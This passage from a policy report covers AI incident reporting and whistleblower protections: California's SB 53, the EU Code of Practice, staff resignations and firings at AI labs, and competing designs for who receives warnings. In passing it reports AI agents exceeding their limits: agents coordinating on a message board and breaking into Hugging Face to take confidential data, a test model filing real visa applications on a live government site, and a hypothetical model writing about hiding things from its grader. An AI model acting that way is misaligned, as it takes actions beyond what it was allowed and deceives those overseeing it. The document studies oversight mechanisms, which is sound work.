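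*The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) argues that national security agencies know their own fields but are inclined towards secrecy and central control, and struggle with technology that companies have developed. It says most agencies outside CAISI "sorely lack" AI expertise. The Mythos episode partly supports this view. CISA waited two months for access, and the Commerce Department shut down a product over a weakness that Anthropic considered trivial, without explaining in writing what the weakness was.

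Secrecy makes such mistakes harder to correct. A company can't fix a flaw that the government won't describe, and outsiders can't tell whether officials treated Anthropic more harshly than OpenAI because of the evidence or because of the political quarrel. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Some evidence would have to stay classified under any process, but the legal grounds, the standard of proof and the right to a reply could still be made public.

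Leicht and Phillips-Robins also fear that companies will report less. If a developer found dangerous biological abilities in its next model, they argue, its executives might hesitate to approach an administration that had reacted like this, and nothing would compel them to. OpenAI's experience illustrates the worry, because the company showed officials its model and then had to limit the release. Anthropic's case supports the argument less directly, since the complaint that led to the restrictions came from another company. It even gives developers a reason to report problems themselves, because a rival may otherwise describe them to officials first.

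So far neither company has gone silent. OpenAI announced its concerns about Astra's hacking ability less than six weeks after the restrictions ended, although by then it was under intense scrutiny and was slowing the model's development anyway. Silence would do the most harm in biology, because software companies can often repair a flaw in weeks, while vaccines and stockpiles of protective equipment take far longer to prepare.

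## Employees and outside researchers who raise the alarm

If a company keeps a dangerous finding to itself, its staff may be the only people who can tell anyone else. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind demanded a "right to warn" in an open letter. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recall in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that the signatories complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from speaking. They also complained that ordinary whistleblower laws protected only people who reported a breach of the law, while the risks they feared were not yet illegal. California and the EU have since given AI workers more protection, but warnings about something legal are still the hardest to make safely.

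### Whom California protects

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code bars employers from punishing any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to a government agency, the police, a superior or a colleague who can fix the problem. The employee is protected even if mistaken, as long as they had "reasonable cause to believe" that someone had broken the law.

SB 53 gave employees more to report by turning several of the companies' promises into legal duties. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* lists examples, including misleading statements about catastrophic risk and failure to report a critical safety incident or follow the company's own safety framework. A salesperson who learns of any of these can report it.

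The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) also protects some employees who report a danger when nobody has broken the law. It calls them "covered employees", meaning those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk, which in practice means a threat to more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property. They may tell the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate or correct the problem. The company may not forbid this by contract.

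It isn't clear how many people the law covers. LawAI notes that a broad reading could include anyone who works on information security, since theft of a model's weights can be a critical safety incident. A narrow reading would include only the team that deals with catastrophic risks. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to the bill had reduced the number of people eligible.

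These rules apply to any general-purpose model that a frontier developer makes, even one below the computing threshold, and in that respect they are broader than the company's own reporting duty.

Large developers must also give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. They must send each employee who uses this channel a monthly update on the investigation and the company's actions. They must also share the reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with any officer or director the employee has accused.

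Employees may use the channel if they believe in good faith that there is a danger, but LawAI points out that the law protects them from retaliation only if they had reasonable cause, which is a stricter test. The law also doesn't forbid the company from trying to identify the sender, which may be easy if, for example, only three people have seen a test result.

The channel is also too slow for an emergency. If an employee had used it on 27 June to report the message board that OpenAI's agents had set up, the first update could have come in late July, after the break-in at Hugging Face.

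An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. Once the employee shows that a protected report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same anyway. A judge can block the punishment while the case continues, and must consider whether the punishment would frighten other staff. These rules are strong, but they help only if the employee sues. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, a small amount for a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

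### A worrying result that breaks no law

Suppose an engineer in San Francisco is testing an unreleased model for a large developer and finds that it gives expert help with making a known virus more infectious. The company has followed its safety framework and made no false statements. The engineer's manager thinks the test was flawed and wants to proceed with the release. SB 53 does not require the company to report the finding to the state before release.

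| Whom the engineer tells | Engineer is a covered employee | Engineer is not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Manager, or a covered colleague who can investigate | Protected | Not protected |
| Anonymous company channel | Protected, given reasonable cause | Not protected |
| California Attorney General, including by hotline | Protected | Not protected |
| Federal authority, such as the FBI or CAISI | Protected | Not protected |
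| Member of Congress | Doubtful | Not protected |
| Cal OES | Not protected | Not protected |
| EU AI Office | Only by the company's promise, if it signed the Code of Practice | Same |
| METR or another outside evaluator | Not protected | Not protected |
| A journalist, or the public on social media | Not protected | Not protected |

The table covers only section 1102.5, SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice, and a lawyer might find other grounds. Cal OES is an odd omission because it receives the companies' own reports. Whether Congress counts as a "federal authority" is doubtful because SB 53 does not define the term.

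A report may achieve little even if the law protects the person who makes it. LawAI notes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken the law, and that no federal agency has established authority over such risks. Of the recipients to whom a report would be protected, CAISI is probably the best for this engineer because its staff could judge whether the result is real. But they could not stop the release, and the center's informal reporting to the White House might worry someone who wants to keep politics out of it.

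Protection also depends on the kind of danger. If the model had instead written code that a human hacker could use to poison a city's water, even a covered engineer would not be protected for reporting it. SB 53 counts a cyberattack as a catastrophic risk only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight, however many people might die. LawAI also notes that the wording seems to exclude a danger that would kill 49 people. New York's general whistleblower law has no such threshold and also protects contractors.

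The engineer is in a much stronger position if the company breaks one of its own commitments. Its framework may require certain safeguards for a model with this ability. If the company goes ahead without them, or plays down the danger in the report it must publish at release, the engineer, whether covered or not, can report a breach of the law to any government agency, including Cal OES. Reading the framework can therefore help the engineer decide what to report. Kodama and Chen recommend talking to a lawyer before using even an internal channel. Many whistleblower lawyers offer a free consultation, and the Contact Hub run by AIWI, a non-profit that supports AI whistleblowers, helps people find one.

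### Europe's channel and the missing federal law

Whistleblowers can contact the EU's AI Office directly through its online tool. From August 2026, the EU's Whistleblowing Directive protects people who report breaches of the AI Act if EU law governs their employment contracts. A researcher at OpenAI's Irish subsidiary would normally qualify, but an engineer in San Francisco would not.

The Directive also protects contractors, and relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. It allows people to go public in limited circumstances, such as an imminent danger to the public. Like California's general law, it protects reports of breaches. But the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a company that ignored an alarming test result might well be in breach. This is harder to argue for an unreleased model, because of the Act's exemption for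 research.

The Code of Practice covers that case better. Its signatories promise not to retaliate against anyone who learns of a systemic risk through work for the company and, with reasonable grounds, tells the authorities, even if nobody has broken the law. Retaliation includes dismissal, demotion, legal action and bad evaluations. Signatories must also remind their workers of the policy every year and let staff challenge decisions about risk. An American engineer could cite this promise, but would probably have to rely on the AI Office to enforce it.

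The United States has no federal whistleblower law written for AI. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which senators from both parties introduced in 2025, would protect employees and contractors who report a substantial and specific danger, even if no law has been broken. Federal protection was still a proposal on 20 August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues urged Congress to strengthen it.

### Two public resignations

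Some employees skip these channels and go public. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in a post on X on 8 September 2026. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards AI that could improve itself. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, notes that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate under such pressure, though he did not call it fake. He thought researchers who saw the hazards carried on because they feared a competitor would go faster if they stopped.

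Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied on X the next day that Coxon was "correct". Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He was giving a personal view, but his reply made it hard to dismiss Coxon as a disgruntled former employee.

The post had more than 100 million views within days. By 12 September, three senators who had disagreed about AI were supporting the same bill, according to *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (The News International, 2026). Three days later, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their AI bill, though no timetable for a vote had been set. Coxon was due to testify on 5 October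 before the New York City Council, which was considering several AI bills, according to *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (The Straits Times, 2026).

Coxon reached national politicians in four days, without naming a model, test or incident for them to investigate. A warning like this can build support for a law, but engineers and regulators can't use it to fix anything.

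David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before leaving after three and a half years, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October, he argued that OpenAI hurried from launch to launch and that AI companies needed the rigour of a nuclear plant. His central point, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), was that a company that learns by trial and error "guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures grow as the systems become more capable. He cited the Hugging Face breach as an example. OpenAI replied that it was continuing to strengthen its safety and security practices.

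OpenAI announced its new safety cases 46 days after Robinson's essay. It had already argued for them in September, so the essay can at most have added to the pressure.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and that Korbak was the technical contact for METR.

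OpenAI and the three researchers disagree about why the company fired them. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information and called this a pattern of misconduct, but gave no details. Korbak said OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He replied, "Talking to METR was my job." Wang said OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and had not acted on her request to remove it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

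On 8 October the researchers published a letter to OpenAI's safety committees in which they denied leaking concerns about the monitoring of the Astra model to the press, and warned that their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They also feared that OpenAI would use the affair to end METR's work or restrict its access. OpenAI answered the next day that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

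Outsiders can't judge the researchers' dismissal without seeing the evidence. A company may have good reason to dismiss someone who mishandles secrets, even if they also raise safety concerns. SB 53 would help the researchers only if a protected report had contributed to their dismissal, and telling METR something doesn't count as one. This is a serious weakness in the law, because an evaluator the company has invited in is a natural choice for staff to confide in. A clear written rule about what staff may share with evaluators would protect both the company and its staff.

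In another disputed dismissal, in January, OpenAI had fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and that the decision had nothing to do with her objections. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody could prove such a dismissal was retaliation, and that other employees will judge for themselves why it happened.

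### Flaws that outsiders find

An outside researcher who finds a flaw normally starts with the developer. SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish a way to contact them whenever they release a new model. Members of the public can report incidents, but not dangerous capabilities, through Cal OES's portal. Researchers can also use the AI Office's tool or, for software flaws, report to CISA.

Outside researchers have less legal protection than employees. AI companies often hire contractors to attack their models and find weaknesses, yet SB 53 does not protect contractors. LawAI points out that the law doesn't protect evaluation companies either, even when they help with a government investigation. The Code of Practice covers more people, because its signatories promise not to retaliate against anyone who learned of the risk through work for them.

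An outside researcher who tests a model without permission may break the developer's terms of use or even hacking laws. Since 2022, the US Justice Department's policy has been not to prosecute good-faith security research, but a company can still sue the researcher or close their account. It is also unclear whether "security research" includes asking a model about pathogens.

Companies respond more readily to testers they know. OpenAI quickly fixed what CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, but it questioned the independent researchers' account of the RubyGems incident. Anthropic disputed the importance of the bypass researchers found in Fable 5. Either company may have been right, but no independent body has publicly settled either dispute.

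Another difficulty is that the same flaw may affect several companies' models. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) describes FLARE-AI, a system that takes a single report from anyone and sends it to every organisation that needs it. When it launched on 1 July, it was still a demonstration, and only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports. Even if many more join, they will still decide what to do with the reports, because FLARE-AI cannot force a developer to fix a flaw.

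Other people have a worry but no firm evidence. MIT Technology Review's *Why We Need an AI Safety Hotline* (2024) proposed an informal hotline that AI workers could call to discuss a concern with an expert before making a formal complaint. Later that year, the group now called AIWI started a similar service, Third Opinion, which puts insiders' questions to independent experts. At California's official hotline, by contrast, the Attorney General's office passes calls to whichever authority it considers appropriate, so a caller who only wants to know whether a test result is alarming may start an official inquiry.

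### False alarms, leaks and the cost of speaking

Expert advice matters because a single test can easily mislead. The engineer's model may have only repeated a textbook, in which case the risk would not count as catastrophic under SB 53. A specialist could discover this in an afternoon and drop the matter. A public false alarm is much harder to withdraw, and it makes people less likely to believe the next warning. Warning officials privately can also do harm. In June, a disputed warning led to the restrictions on Anthropic's models.

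A true warning can also do damage if it contains too much detail. An engineer who published the virus result in full would help anyone who wanted to repeat it. SB 53 reduces this danger by exempting employees' reports, like companies' incident reports, from public records requests, but LawAI notes that it does not require the Attorney General to keep the sender's identity confidential. Someone who does go public can give a journalist or legislator enough to start asking questions by saying that a company is ignoring a dangerous result, without explaining how to obtain it.

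Employees who raise the alarm can lose a great deal. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked losing nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, so publicity protected him better than the law did. An unknown engineer with a technical complaint can't count on the same press attention.

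There is no public count of how often AI staff in California use the protected channels. From January 2027, the Attorney General must report each year to the Legislature and the Governor on warnings from covered employees, without identifying anyone. A low number will be hard to interpret, because it could mean there was little to report or people were afraid to report.

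## Proposals for who should be told first

People with a warning about an AI model often have to work out which office to approach. Three groups of American researchers proposed ways to fix this in the summer of 2024, two years before the Hugging Face breach, and others have followed. The proposals differ on whom a company should tell first and on whether the government should wait to be told.

### Five designs

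O'Brien and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, want Congress to create a single office, called the coordinator, to receive reports of dangerous capabilities. If a company found partway through training that its model could break into power grids, it would tell the coordinator, which would pass the report to a working group led by the agency that knows most about that danger, in this case CISA. CISA would repeat the test and alert the National Security Council while the company tightened its security. Agencies would then use the model to find and repair flaws in the grid before a hostile country built a similar model.

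The plan assumes a small office with 15 staff and a budget of about $8 million a year, which is still most of what CAISI has to spend. It also assumes between 100 and 1,000 reports a year, at first mostly from five to ten companies. The coordinator would also keep any report that no agency is equipped to handle, such as one about a model that can copy itself to other machines.

In *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) proposes that AI companies notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. Before releasing a model, a company would write a "national security case", a safety case arguing that the model does not threaten national security. Any later event that weakens a claim in the case would count as an incident. For example, a company would have to notify the agency if it had claimed that its model could not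 help an amateur attack the electricity grid, and then caught someone using it to attack a substation. The agency would coordinate the emergency response, investigate the cause and order changes at every company with the same weakness.

This trigger is clever because the company largely defines an incident in advance, when nobody is in a hurry. But it rewards companies for claiming as little as possible. Ortega acknowledges this and suggests that the government review each case before release. A bigger limitation is that the proposal covers only models already released to the public, so it would not have covered the internal model that drove the Hugging Face attack. Ortega notes that companies could in principle write such cases for internal use too.

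Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, propose that the government look for emerging risks itself. Officials would interview researchers at the three to five leading developers, perhaps every month, and auditors would work inside the companies, as federal inspectors do at American nuclear plants. Employees could call a hotline staffed by people trained to recognise an AI emergency. A new office would prepare plans, run drills and alert the president's advisers. Wasil and colleagues worry that a junior official might receive a credible warning and not know whom to tell, or that a senior official might not see why a model that is very good at AI research could be dangerous.

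Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024), in *Message Incoming* for the Federation of American Scientists, propose a voluntary hub, probably at NIST, where companies, researchers and members of the public could report incidents and hazards in confidence. They prefer NIST to CISA because NIST does not punish anyone and they doubt CISA has the expertise to handle, for example, chemical and biological threats. Companies that let other contributors see a redacted version of their reports would get earlier or fuller access to the hub's data. The hub would cost an estimated $10 million to $25 million a year.

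Arnold and Llerena criticize SB 53 and therefore propose wider reporting triggers and a short first notice followed by a fuller report. They also want the reports to reach federal experts and allied governments. They would shift attention from released models to unreleased ones, and would make the theft of a model or a loss of control reportable even if nobody has been hurt.

| Design | Is reporting compulsory? | First recipient | Who hears next |
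|---|---|---|---|
| Single coordinator | Preferably, for developers | A new federal office | Agencies and companies that can defend against the danger |
| 24-hour notice | Yes | A government agency with power to order changes | Others needed to contain the incident |
| Auditors, interviews and a hotline | Partly, since officials also go and look | An auditor, interviewer or hotline expert | An emergency office, then the president's advisers |
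| NIST hub | No | NIST | Other agencies, contributors and, in less detail, the public |
| Wider triggers with a short first notice | Yes | The agency named in the law | Federal experts, allies and, where safe, the public |

### What governments have adopted

President Trump's executive order of June 2026 adopted part of the coordinator idea with its clearinghouse for software flaws. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Treasury leads the clearinghouse with the national cyber director, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, but had not specifically requested money for it in the 2027 budget. The clearinghouse is much narrower than the coordinator, which would take reports of every kind of dangerous capability.

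The NSA runs the order's classified testing process. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, calls this a significant choice because it has an intelligence agency lead the evaluation of commercial models. The firm also thinks companies could come to feel bound by the voluntary arrangements.

The White House went further in October, when its new Super Intelligence Force said developers must disclose incidents immediately (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). It put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing the process. The announcement followed Anthropic's disclosure that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website, after the practice form it was meant to fill in failed to load. NIST, the NSA and CISA also published voluntary practices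 for handling incidents during training.

"Immediately" is even faster than Ortega's 24 hours, but it is unclear what happens to a company that does not report, because no federal law appears to require these reports. A House bill introduced on 25 June would require developers to report dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The bill is apparently the AI Incident Reporting Act, which *У США хочуть зобов’язати AI-компанії повідомляти про небезпечні збої* (2026), from the Ukrainian site InternetUA, describes in more detail. Developers would have seven days to tell the Commerce Department, which would have 48 hours to tell Congress about high-risk cases. Reportable incidents would include attempts to evade control, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access, and fines could reach $2 million.

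Congress has been slow to advance such bills. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September. One of the 11 would require incident reports and outside audits.

The staged reports in Europe's Code of Practice come closest to the proposed short notice and fuller report. OpenAI has adopted safety cases, but it decides for itself whether one still holds. No government is known to station auditors permanently inside an AI company. The closest equivalent is the annual audit that Illinois will require from 2028, but annual auditors will miss most of what permanent ones would see.

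### The choices behind any design

Wei and Heim break a reporting system down into seven choices: what it is for, who sends and receives reports, what type of incident it covers, how close to harm an event must come to count, whether reporting is mandatory, who learns the reporter's identity, and what the recipient does afterwards. The purpose largely determines the rest. A system can help an industry learn from its mistakes or hold companies responsible for them, but few systems do both well, since people are less candid with someone who may fine them. Wei and Heim conclude that a government wanting both may need separate systems. Ortega's agency would have to serve both purposes, because it would investigate what went wrong and then order the company to change.

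There is decent evidence that compulsory reporting changes behaviour. Wei and Heim cite a study of American laws that made companies report data breaches to state attorneys general. Complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average, possibly because companies became more careful. The wording of the laws mattered a great deal. Where a law exempted encrypted data, companies did not report breaches even when the thieves had taken the key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. AI companies would have at least as much room to argue over the meaning of a word like "deception".

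Compulsory systems mostly collect reports of serious harm, though, and most incidents cause no harm. In one hospital study, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. Voluntary systems are better at collecting reports of harmless incidents, if people use them. NASA's aviation system has received more than two million reports since 1975, but only 23 of about 800 American railway companies joined a railway system modelled on it and also run by NASA.

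The choice between confidential and public reporting also affects how much people report. In a survey of healthcare providers, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report an incident if lawyers could not obtain the report for a lawsuit. But injured patients may then find it harder to prove what happened.

The evidence on how many recipients there should be is mixed. Farm workers, doctors and poison control centres each know part of what pesticides do to people, so the United States collects reports from all of them. In cybersecurity, however, 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements between them, some of which overlap. A company under attack may spend hours filling in forms for several agencies, none of which gets complete information.

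### Nuclear power, aviation and cybersecurity

Other dangerous industries have settled most of these questions, at least on paper.

| Field | Deadline | Recipient | Protection for the reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1 to 24 hours, depending on severity | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Law against retaliation towards workers who raise safety concerns |
| Aviation accidents | Immediately | National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates but does not regulate | The recipient cannot issue fines |
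| Aviation near misses | Voluntary | NASA | NASA removes names, and the regulator mostly cannot use reports to punish |
| Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure | 72 hours under a 2022 law | CISA | Limits on legal liability, following a 2015 law on sharing threat information |
| Cyber incidents at federal agencies | 1 hour | CISA | None specific to the report |

The nuclear industry's reporting triggers may be the most useful part for AI. Ortega describes a 2024 case in which a plant had to notify the regulator because a backup containment structure had been out of action for eight hours, although there was no sign of a meltdown. Laboratories doing genetic engineering have 24 hours to tell the National Institutes of Health when an organism escapes containment, even if it came nowhere near infecting anyone. Neither rule requires the operator to judge how much the risk of catastrophe has risen.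 A rule that required a report when an AI agent took unauthorised control of a computer system would work the same way.

These rules are harder to apply to capabilities. An engineer can see that a valve has failed, but may need weeks of testing to learn whether a model helps someone make a weapon. Incidents can also be hard to count. A plane crash is one event, but Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether the same AI failure, repeated many times, counts as one incident or many. For example, requiring a separate report on every agent that used OpenAI's message board would have made little sense.

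The nuclear industry's use of resident inspectors might work well for AI. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the US nuclear regulator put at least two of its staff in every plant. A government could afford to do the same at AI companies, since only a handful of them train the most capable models. Recruiting inspectors would be harder, because anyone who can understand a frontier training run could earn far more by working on one.

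Aviation's voluntary system is less promising. Wei and Heim point out that airlines and their regulator built a close working relationship, and that labour unions help run some of the reporting programmes. AI companies compete fiercely, keep technical details secret and have almost no unions. An AI hub could easily end up like the railways' version. The NIST plan's answer, giving contributors better access to the data, is sensible, but a company ahead of its rivals may feel it has little to learn from them.

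The government is also less able to act directly on a report about AI than on one about aviation. On 11 September 2001 the aviation regulator closed American airspace within about an hour of the first attack, because it already controlled that airspace. No official can directly shut down a model running in a company's data centre. In June the Commerce Department got two of Anthropic's models withdrawn within a day, but Anthropic's staff had to turn them off.

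*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives two good reasons to borrow from these industries anyway. A reporting system can reveal dangers that regulators did not think to list. It is also fairly cheap, since companies pay for a report only after an incident, and the state can ask for less paperwork when the incident is minor.

### Three invented warnings

The differences between the designs become clear when they are applied to particular warnings. Suppose three companies each have a warning to report. At the first, testers find that an unreleased model can guide a beginner through making a virus more infectious. The second discovers on a Friday night that someone has copied the weights of its best unreleased model. At the third, a model in training has written about hiding something from its grader in 12 of 40,000 samples, and the researchers disagree about whether this means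 anything.

| Design | Help with a virus | Stolen weights | Possible deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single coordinator | Coordinator, then a biology working group | Coordinator, if its remit covers theft | Coordinator, which keeps the case |
| 24-hour notice | Nobody before release | Nobody, as the model is unreleased | Nobody |
| Auditors, interviews and a hotline | Auditor or interviewer | Auditor, then the emergency office | Auditor or interviewer |
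| NIST hub | NIST, if the company chooses | NIST, if the company chooses | NIST, if the company chooses |
| Wider triggers with a short first notice | The agency named in the law | The same agency, at once | The same agency, probably in a periodic report |

#### Help with a virus

For the virus, telling the coordinator first works best. O'Brien and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a health or defence agency checks the finding in a government laboratory. Companies that sell made-to-order DNA then improve their screening, which mostly compares orders with known pathogens and might miss a new design. Health agencies can also start work on vaccines sooner.

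However, the agencies in this example can only ask the developer to restrict access to the model. If the company told only the coordinator, and not even its own safety committee, it might release the model on schedule while officials were still preparing. Ortega's agency could order changes, but it would not hear about the risk until the model was in public use. By then the warning could be too late, especially if the company had published the weights.

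An auditor inside the company might hear of the result first, perhaps while the testers were still debating it. But if the auditor told nobody else, knowledge of the result would stay inside the company. The NIST hub could ask biologists elsewhere in government for help, but only if the company reported the result.

#### Stolen weights

The theft of a model's weights requires a faster response from different people. Whoever has the weights can run the model without its safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. Wasil and colleagues therefore focus mostly on prevention. Intelligence agencies might notice a foreign government planning a theft, and an auditor who knew people at both the agencies and the company could warn the right engineers in time.

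After the theft, the NIST hub would be a poor choice as the only office to alert, since it cannot trace a thief or search anyone's premises. Sharing even a redacted report with other companies might also show the thief how much investigators knew. Wei and Heim observe that sharing details of safety hazards is essential for learning, but sharing details of security flaws carries risks, so an office that handles both may need different rules for each.

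The short first notice suits this case well because the company could send two sentences on Friday night and go back to fixing the security flaw. The notice would be much less useful if the law required the company to send it to a state agency, which can do little about a foreign intelligence service. But if only the FBI knew, other developers with the same flaw would remain exposed, and agencies responsible for hospitals or power stations would not know what the thief could now do. An earlier report to the coordinator would help because, even if the theft itself fell outside the coordinator's remit, the coordinator would already have a record of the model's dangerous abilities.

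#### Possible deception

The 12 odd samples are the hardest case for every design, because a company that wanted to follow the rules would not know whether it had anything to report. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, found no consensus on the best warning signs that people are losing control of a model, and no clear threshold for an emergency response.

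Auditors have an advantage because they need not wait for the company to decide. They could read the samples, ask for more tests and find out whether worried researchers had been overruled. But they could not easily compare companies. A dozen strange samples at one developer may be noise, but the same pattern at three developers with similar training methods would be hard to dismiss. The coordinator or the NIST hub could notice such a pattern if the companies reported it.

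But neither could stop the training run. If only the hub were told, the company would lose nothing by continuing, and a real problem might get worse while NIST waited for more examples. A security agency would be an even worse choice. It might ignore a warning that didn't resemble a cyberattack, or restrict a model because of 12 sentences that its own developers couldn't interpret.

### Where the designs disagree

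The argument for fast reporting is that a warning can lose its value within hours. If Ortega's 24-hour rule had covered internal models and takeovers of a company's own systems, OpenAI's report would have been due on 6 July, the day before it restarted its tests. Under the House bill's seven-day deadline, the report would have been due on 12 July, the day after the agents took confidential data from Hugging Face.

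The best argument for allowing more time to report is that early reports are often wrong and writing them distracts the people who are fixing the problem. Arnold and Llerena think a fuller, later report is enough for many incidents, including ones like the Hugging Face breach, and that only a few need an immediate response from the police or others. Sending a two-sentence notice first and a fuller report later would address most of these concerns. It would still leave open what officials may do in response to the notice, which matters more than the deadline. The restrictions on Anthropic's models in June followed a claim that the company still disputes. A short notice should be enough to justify questions from officials, and perhaps a brief pause, but longer restrictions should wait for evidence.

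The argument for confidentiality is strongest in the virus case, where a public report would help people who want to do harm. But Arnold and Llerena point out how much outsiders contributed after the Hugging Face breach. Academics, sceptics and employees of rival companies publicly asked many of the most useful questions, and most of these people would never have seen a confidential report. Officials can also use secrecy to hide inaction. Software security's compromise of keeping a flaw secret for a fixed time works less well for biology, because there may be no repair that makes publication safe.

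The best argument for a single recipient is that a worried person needs to know whom to call. O'Brien and colleagues add that a company would have to build only one relationship and learn one set of forms. Under their proposal, the agencies that know about viruses or power grids would still handle the response. They describe a single coordinator as a minimum and would leave companies free to call other officials directly.

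The argument for several recipients is that any one of them can fail. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems gives hackers a target. A single office can also lose its director, its budget or its independence, as CAISI's troubles in 2026 showed. And if its staff misread a report, as OpenAI's did on 27 June, nobody else can correct them. A second recipient would reduce that risk with little extra work if the company could send both the same form. The two would have to agree on who acts first, or each might assume that the other was handling the report.
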